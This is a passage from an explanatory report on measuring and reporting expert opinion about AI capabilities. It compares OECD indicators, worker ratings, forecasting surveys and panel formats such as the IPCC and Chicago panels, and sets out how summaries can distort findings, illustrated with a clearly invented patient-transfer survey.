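| Science | 65% core group, 57% newcomers (2022) | 65% | 85% |

The mathematics results come from the OECD's *Putting AI to the test*, which also reports that students answered 51% of the same questions correctly and that both versions beat the average student in reading and science. The reading score comes from the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills*, and the science scores come from an article by OECD staff on the education site EdCentral. The article's mathematics figures (28% and 46%) differ from those in *Putting AI to the test*, so its science figures may also be inexact.

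In science, the core group's average confidence matched GPT-3.5's score almost exactly. But this doesn't show that the experts knew which questions the model would get right, because overestimates on some questions could have cancelled out underestimates on others. Their ratings were out of date within months, when GPT-4 scored 20 points higher.

In mathematics the experts appear to have been too optimistic. Differences between the problems in PISA and the adult test may explain part of the gap. Differences in the rules may explain another part, because nobody had adapted GPT for the purpose. In 2022 the four specialists thought AI would soon pass the numeracy test. That view has held up better, since AI systems reached gold level at the mathematical Olympiad less than three years later.

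### Do workers judge AI better than AI researchers do?

AI researchers may not know what good work looks like in a law office or a repair shop. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* instead asked people with experience of the job to rate AI answers. Its July 2026 version draws on more than 60,000 ratings of the answers that 41 language models gave to 12,078 examples of work tasks. Workers first confirmed that an example was realistic, then rated each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A rating of 7 or more meant that the manager could use the answer without changes.

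Workers judged 60% of the answers good enough to use, 49.7% at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% better than an average worker's. The share good enough to use ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered only the written side of the job. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, leading models' success rate rose from about 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

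These ratings are closer to direct measures than the OECD's expert judgements are, because the workers saw what the machine had produced, while the OECD's experts had to imagine it. The main weakness is that a worker reading a contract clause or a repair plan can't tell whether it would fail in use. The study also doesn't cover physical tasks such as the patient transfer. It used GPT-4 to select tasks, keeping those on which GPT-4 predicted that a language model would cut the time needed by at least 10%.

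On METR's tasks, AI's success rate drops steeply as tasks get longer, but in the workers' ratings, the share of usable answers was only 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks ten times as long. The two measures use different tasks and standards, so this difference doesn't mean that either is wrong. People who know a job don't always rate AI's work generously. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful.

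None of this shows that workers are more accurate than AI researchers, because no researchers rated the same answers or predicted the results. A fair test would be to show AI researchers and a second group of workers only the task descriptions from a few hundred of the examples, and ask both groups what share of a named model's answers a manager would accept. Their predictions could then be checked against the existing ratings. Researchers would probably be better at predicting how the model would answer, but workers would probably be better at predicting whether a manager would accept the answer.

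### Does closer agreement mean greater accuracy?

The evidence is thin and gives little reason to treat agreement as a sign of accuracy. The medians of LEAP's three groups were within half an hour of one another on the time horizon, and within weeks a model had almost reached all three medians. In the OECD's numeracy studies, the average majority was larger in 2016 (74%) than in 2021 and 2022 (62%). Yet the 2016 panel thought AI could answer about 80% of the questions, compared with 66% for the second panel. The 2016 estimate looks even further from what GPT later managed in mathematics, although the 2016 panel was judging older technology.

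Some simple algebra explains why agreement deserves no credit of its own. For any set of numerical forecasts:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their forecasts

Suppose a robot will succeed in 60 of 100 patient transfers. If two experts both predict 40, each is wrong by 20, and so is their average. If they predict 40 and 80, each is still wrong by 20, but their average is exactly right. When individual errors are the same size, the panel that disagrees more has the more accurate average. This helps explain why combining forecasts improved accuracy so much in the 2022 tournament.

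LEAP's close agreement may also come from a shared source. Many of its members may have followed the same trend, just as the 12 experts had all read the same benchmark results.

As more of LEAP's questions resolve, its organisers could properly test whether forecasts are more accurate on questions where experts' forecasts are closer together. They would need to compare questions of similar difficulty, because experts might simply agree more about what is easy to predict.

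## How should consensus and disagreement be reported?

Experts can agree closely and still be wrong, so a health ministry that receives a panel's verdict on the patient transfer also needs to know how much evidence the experts had, how many of them disagreed and why. Organisations that report expert opinion present this information in very different ways.

### Five working formats

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) grades evidence and agreement separately. Under its 2010 guidance, authors describe the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They can then combine the two grades into one of five levels of confidence. Probability has its own scale, on which "likely" means a chance of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

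If 12 roboticists agree about the patient transfer because they all read the same paper, the right label is "limited evidence, high agreement". If several good trials gave conflicting results, the right label is "medium evidence, low agreement". Authors might report both as "low confidence", but the ministry should pay for a new trial in the first case and find out why the existing trials' results differed in the second.

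IPCC authors can also give a range without a best estimate. In 2013 they reported that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would likely warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 °C in the long run, but gave no best estimate because different lines of evidence supported different values. By 2021 they had enough agreement to give a best estimate of 3 °C. The format's main weakness is that authors choose the grades through discussion, so readers can't see how many would have chosen a different grade.

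The University of Chicago's panel of economists publishes every member's answer. A few dozen prominent economists respond to a short statement on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with options for "uncertain" and "no opinion". They also rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and can add a comment. The results page lists each person's name, answer and confidence, and shows who didn't reply. The economist David Autor reported that in a 2014 poll, 43% agreed that information technology and automation were a central reason for stagnant American wages, while 28% disagreed.

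The Chicago panel also publishes totals weighted by confidence, which improve on unweighted totals only if the more confident experts know more. If three roboticists agree with a statement, each with a confidence of 9, and six disagree, each with a confidence of 4, then a third of them agree, but the weighted share is 27 ÷ 51, or 53%.

Publishing experts' names makes them accountable, but it could deter company engineers, who already worry about secrecy, and anyone with an unpopular opinion. A panel on AI could instead publish each answer with the expert's specialism and sector, though even that might identify someone in a small specialism.

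The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes disputes in words. For example, it says that some economists expect new work to make up for the jobs lost to automation, while others expect employment and wages to fall significantly. It doesn't say how many economists hold each view. Since 2025 the team has also published shorter updates between the annual editions, because AI is changing so quickly. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* gives the example of reasoning models, which were new when the first edition appeared and were everyday tools by the first update.

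The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) represents a "broad consensus" among the panel's 40 members, none of whom has to endorse every point. The panel sets competing forecasts side by side and notes where experts contest an interpretation, such as AI's role in particular elections. It also lists subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, which usefully separates missing evidence from disagreement. But the panel doesn't grade the evidence or agreement behind its findings, so readers can't tell whether 25 or 39 members supported a given sentence. The United Nations plans regular assessments and shorter thematic briefs, and the panel could add a private vote on the main findings of each.

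The monthly LEAP surveys report their results the most numerically, using medians, quartiles, charts of all the answers and comparisons between groups. In spring 2026, members divided 100% among possible levels of AI's importance by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts on average gave 35% to the level of electricity, 24% to that of agriculture and 11% to that of the rise of humans. The institute also counts how many people ranked each level as the most likely, which helps to reveal a split. Among experts who had answered the question before, 53% ranked electricity's level as the most likely.

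### What one level hides

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators compress their results much more, placing current systems on a five-level scale for each of nine abilities. Level 1 covers problems AI has already solved, and level 5 is the full human ability. The table shows these placements and some of the OECD's detail behind them.

| Ability | Level | Detail behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Applies to the best language models; Apple's Siri is a low 2. |
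| Social interaction | 2 | ChatGPT 4o has a good social memory but no body. Sony's robot AIBO has a body but is worse at social problems. |
| Problem solving | 2 | Applies to logic-based planners. Language models are at 3 for understanding everyday wording but nearer 1 for the kinds of problems they can handle. |
| Creativity | 3 | Existing tests cover only the lower levels. |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 to 3 | Based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. |
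| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Based on how systems are designed, not on test scores. |
| Vision | 3 | Half of the applications examined were at level 2. |
| Manipulation | 2 | Factory arms do set tasks well but struggle with fragile or irregular objects. |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Based on published research, workshops and interviews. |

The level describes the best reliable performance, not typical performance. For vision, the OECD's experts examined 120 applications from a database of more than 600. Half were at level 2, many at levels 1 and 3, three at level 4 and none at level 5. The experts chose level 3 because it was the highest level at which they found robust performance. An ordinary vision system on the market would probably be at level 2 or below.

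A single level also groups together different kinds of machines. ChatGPT 4o and AIBO are both at level 2 for social interaction, but neither could replace the other. A nurse needs both a body and the ability to converse well, and the scale doesn't show whether any one machine has both.

A level is also not enough to settle the question about the patient transfer. For manipulation, a typical task at level 2 is putting toy blocks into a container, and one at level 5 is helping a person to dress, which is the closest example to moving a patient. That suggests robots in general are far from ready to move patients. But a machine built only to lift patients could do that job well and still rate poorly, because the higher levels are for robots that can cope with many objects and settings.

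Readers can't see disagreement in a single level either. According to the OECD, 32 experts wrote the technical chapters and another 25 reviewed them. The robotics team used workshops and interviews to build a consensus among researchers, but the published rating of 2 doesn't show whether a third of them would have preferred 1 or 3. The vision ratings also cover 32 component abilities, based on the literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT 4o's answers. The chatbot learned from much of the same literature, so its answers add little independent evidence.

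Levels on different scales aren't equivalent, because the OECD compares AI with average people on some scales and with human experts on others. An average of the nine scales would therefore mean little. The OECD calls the indicators a beta version and accepts that it still has to build a firmer consensus about them. Its technical volume contains responses to reviewers' comments and a tenth scale, for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the release.

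### Ratings from November 2024

The OECD's ratings are about two years old. If AI's time horizon on software tasks doubles every four to seven months, as the United Nations reports, it grows by a factor of 11 to 64 in two years. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The OECD's low rating for the kinds of problems that language models can handle is therefore useful only as a historical record.

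The manipulation rating may be less out of date, since machines have still not clearly matched shop staff at folding laundry. But its age is a reason to check it again before using it. Anyone who quotes a level should put the date in the same sentence, as in "In November 2024 the OECD rated robots' manipulation at level 2 of 5."

Old ratings can also go unnoticed in new research. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, the 2026 paper that compares AI with the requirements of occupations, refers in its abstract to "current AI capabilities" without dating the ratings. If it uses the 2024 levels, it probably understates how close AI is to meeting the requirements of jobs that depend on reasoning.

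The OECD planned its first update for the beginning of 2026. It also planned to recruit a panel during 2025 for its monthly expert survey, which would follow the Chicago model. The survey could show early on that researchers were making progress on problems that had been too hard for the field.

Neither had appeared on the project's website by mid-2026. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, which drew comments in February, lists updating the indicators as a priority for the year but doesn't mention the panel. In June the project's main page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, included the exposure measure but no new ratings or expert survey.

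The Chicago format would suit the OECD if the questions were longer. Economists can judge a one-sentence statement because they share its vocabulary, but the patient transfer needs a much longer description. A standing panel could read that description once and then answer the same question every few months. The OECD would get comparable answers, and the experts would have little extra to read.

### How summaries distort

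In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a LEAP survey with a question about ForecastBench, its test of how well AI systems forecast. The test compares them with a group of superforecasters from 2024. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat that group's score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. A blog post summarising the survey called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting.

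Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) calls this misleading. The full report explained that many forecasters thought an early AI win would prove little. Many of the questions concern weather, sport and finance, where plentiful data helps AI. The superforecasters' score comes from one exercise in 2024, and the AI systems answer different questions, so the organisers have to adjust the scores for difficulty. New systems also take the test every two weeks, so one might eventually win by luck. If each of 260 independent attempts had a 1% chance of a lucky win, the chance of at least one such win would be about 93%.

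The institute can reasonably defend its blog post. The passage began by noting that people debated the significance of beating top human forecasters, its three dates were correct, and "bullish" is a fair description of the group with the earliest date. But the post left out that some superforecasters gave early dates because they thought the test favoured machines, which it could have explained in one more sentence.

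Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, so it gains if clients believe that machines can't replace superforecasters. It also chose the more impressive-sounding figure when it called superforecasters "almost 50% more accurate" than the best AI on one type of question. The error scores were 0.40 for the superforecasters and 0.59 for the AI, so the superforecasters' error was 32% lower. The institute has an interest too, because it runs the test. Neither organization says how many superforecasters doubted that the milestone mattered. Asking them a second survey question, about what an AI win would show, would have provided that number.

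A headline can also omit a condition. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced a median forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would occur by 2050. That date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without the assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.80 × 50%, or 40%, and the date by which the chance reaches 50% moves to about 2057. The experts were also forecasting a narrower event than the headline suggests, namely that most LEAP members would agree such a system existed. The definition in the main text required AI to outperform the 90th percentile of professionals, while a footnote referred to the top human performance.

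The United Nations report contains similar slips. According to its main text, the median economist in a recent survey expects AI to contribute 1.2% a year to productivity growth by 2030, but a footnote gives 1.2% as total productivity growth, including growth that would happen without AI. The difference matters because the same paragraph cites an estimate that AI will add less than 1% in total over ten years, whereas 1.2% a year would add about 13%.

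The footnote adds that the experts' debate is not about "whether AI advances". The survey is almost certainly the one by Karger and colleagues, in which economists did disagree about how fast AI would progress, though this disagreement made little difference to their growth forecasts. To catch such errors, someone who ran the original survey should check every sentence that summarises it.

### What a report must state

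The table lists what a report on expert opinion should contain, with entries from an invented survey about the patient transfer.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Population | People who have worked in the past three years on robots that handle heavy or fragile objects |
| Sampling frame | 2,400 names from conferences, patents, engineering societies and companies; few from Africa or Latin America |
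| Response rate | 600 invited at random, 150 answered (25%) |
| Exact question | Full text, including the patient's weight and the time allowed to prepare the machine |
| Date | 2–27 March 2026 |
| Full distribution | 0%: 45 people; 25%: 40; 50%: 15; 75%: 20; 100%: 10 |
| "Don't know" | 20 of 150 (13%) |
| Subgroups | 18 of 40 company engineers leaned towards "yes", and 12 of 90 academics |
| First and final answers | The median fell from 50% to 25%; 31 people changed their answer, 22 of them after seeing a failed trial |
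| Reasons for disagreement | Most who said "yes" knew of a lifting device that most academics had not seen |
| Conflicts of interest | 11 respondents worked for makers of lifting robots; the ministry paid for the survey |

Readers can use these entries to check the headline. Of the 130 people who gave a percentage, 85 leaned towards "no". That is 65% of those who gave a percentage and 57% of all 150 respondents. A report can use either figure if it says which group it describes, but "65% of experts" would be wrong.

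The subgroup results matter even more here. Overall, 23% of those who gave a percentage leaned towards "yes", but the share was 45% among company engineers and 13% among academics. If company engineers make up half the field, the weighted share is 29%. A ministry would also want to know whether the engineers who leaned towards "yes" included the 11 people with a commercial interest, so the organisers should publish those 11 people's answers separately. Removing them could be a mistake, because they may be the ones who have seen the device work.

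Organisers should report the survey's date and any event during the survey that could have changed opinions, such as the METR result that appeared three days before LEAP's spring 2026 survey closed. They can report the answers from before and after the event separately.

For small groups, counts are better than percentages. "67% of touch-sensing specialists" suggests a far larger group than "two of three touch-sensing specialists". If publishing a subgroup's answers would identify someone who asked for anonymity, the organisers can merge the subgroup with a similar one and explain why.

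### Two schools of thought and no average

Organisers should report two schools of thought when the answers form two clusters with few people in between, each side has its own reasons, and the split remains after everyone has read the same description and seen the same evidence. The report should then give each group's size, typical answer and main argument, and the evidence that would change its members' minds. It should not give an overall average.

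Experts' answers can differ without the panel containing separate schools of thought. If a split disappears once the organisers clarify the question, it was only a misunderstanding. If a panel divides 11 to one, the organisers should report one dissenter and that person's reason, since giving both sides equal space would make the division look much larger than it is. If answers are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a median with its quartiles describes them better than a division into schools.

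One good reason to average a divided panel's answers is to compare the expected benefits of several projects. A ministry doing this may need one probability for each project, and the mean is defensible if the ministry has no reason to trust one side more. The mean belongs in the ministry's calculation, with a note about the split, and not in the headline.

The two invented panels of 12 both average 50%, but their reports should be very different. For Panel A, which splits six to six:

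In March 2026 the ministry asked 12 specialists, chosen for variety and not at random, whether any existing machine could move a half-paralysed patient from a bed to a wheelchair. Six thought a machine probably or certainly could, six thought it probably or certainly could not, and nobody chose "maybe". The first group pointed to a purpose-built lifting device, while the second expected the device to fail if a patient suddenly lost balance.

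For Panel B, most of whose members chose the middle answer:

In March 2026 the ministry put the same question to 12 other specialists, also chosen for variety. Eight answered "maybe", two thought a machine probably could do it, and two thought it probably could not. Most knew of no trial with real patients, so the answers reflect a lack of evidence rather than an even chance of success.

Neither report uses the word "consensus", because 12 chosen people can't establish one for a field.

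### Changed minds or changed members

When a standing panel's average changes, organisers can separate changed minds from changed membership by dividing people into those who answered both times, those who left and those who joined:

change in average = change among those who stayed + *j* × (joiners' average − stayers' new average) − *l* × (leavers' average − stayers' old average)

Here *j* is the joiners' share of the second survey and *l* is the leavers' share of the first. Suppose 100 experts rate the patient transfer in each survey. Eighty of them take part in both and average 40% each time. The other 20 average 20% in the first survey and then leave, and the 20 joiners who replace them average 60%. The panel's average rises from 36% to 44%. The formula gives 0 + 0.2 × 20 − 0.2 × (−20) = 8 points, so the whole rise comes from the change in membership.

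Even when the same people answer twice, the average can change only slightly while individual answers move further in both directions. In LEAP, 264 experts and superforecasters gave two answers, nine months apart, to a question about AI's importance by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 15% of participants raised their answer by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

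Some of those movements may not be changes of opinion, because people asked for a number twice often give slightly different ones, especially if they have forgotten the first. To measure this, organisers could ask a random group of members the same question again after two weeks, when the technology is unlikely to have changed much. If 20% of them moved by more than a point in that time, this inconsistency would account for most of the 26% who moved in nine months.

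Panel members who stay may also differ from those who leave. If members who find AI unimpressive get bored and drop out, any change in the remaining members' opinions won't represent the original panel. Organisers can give more weight to remaining members who resemble those who left, and ask departing members the main question one last time.
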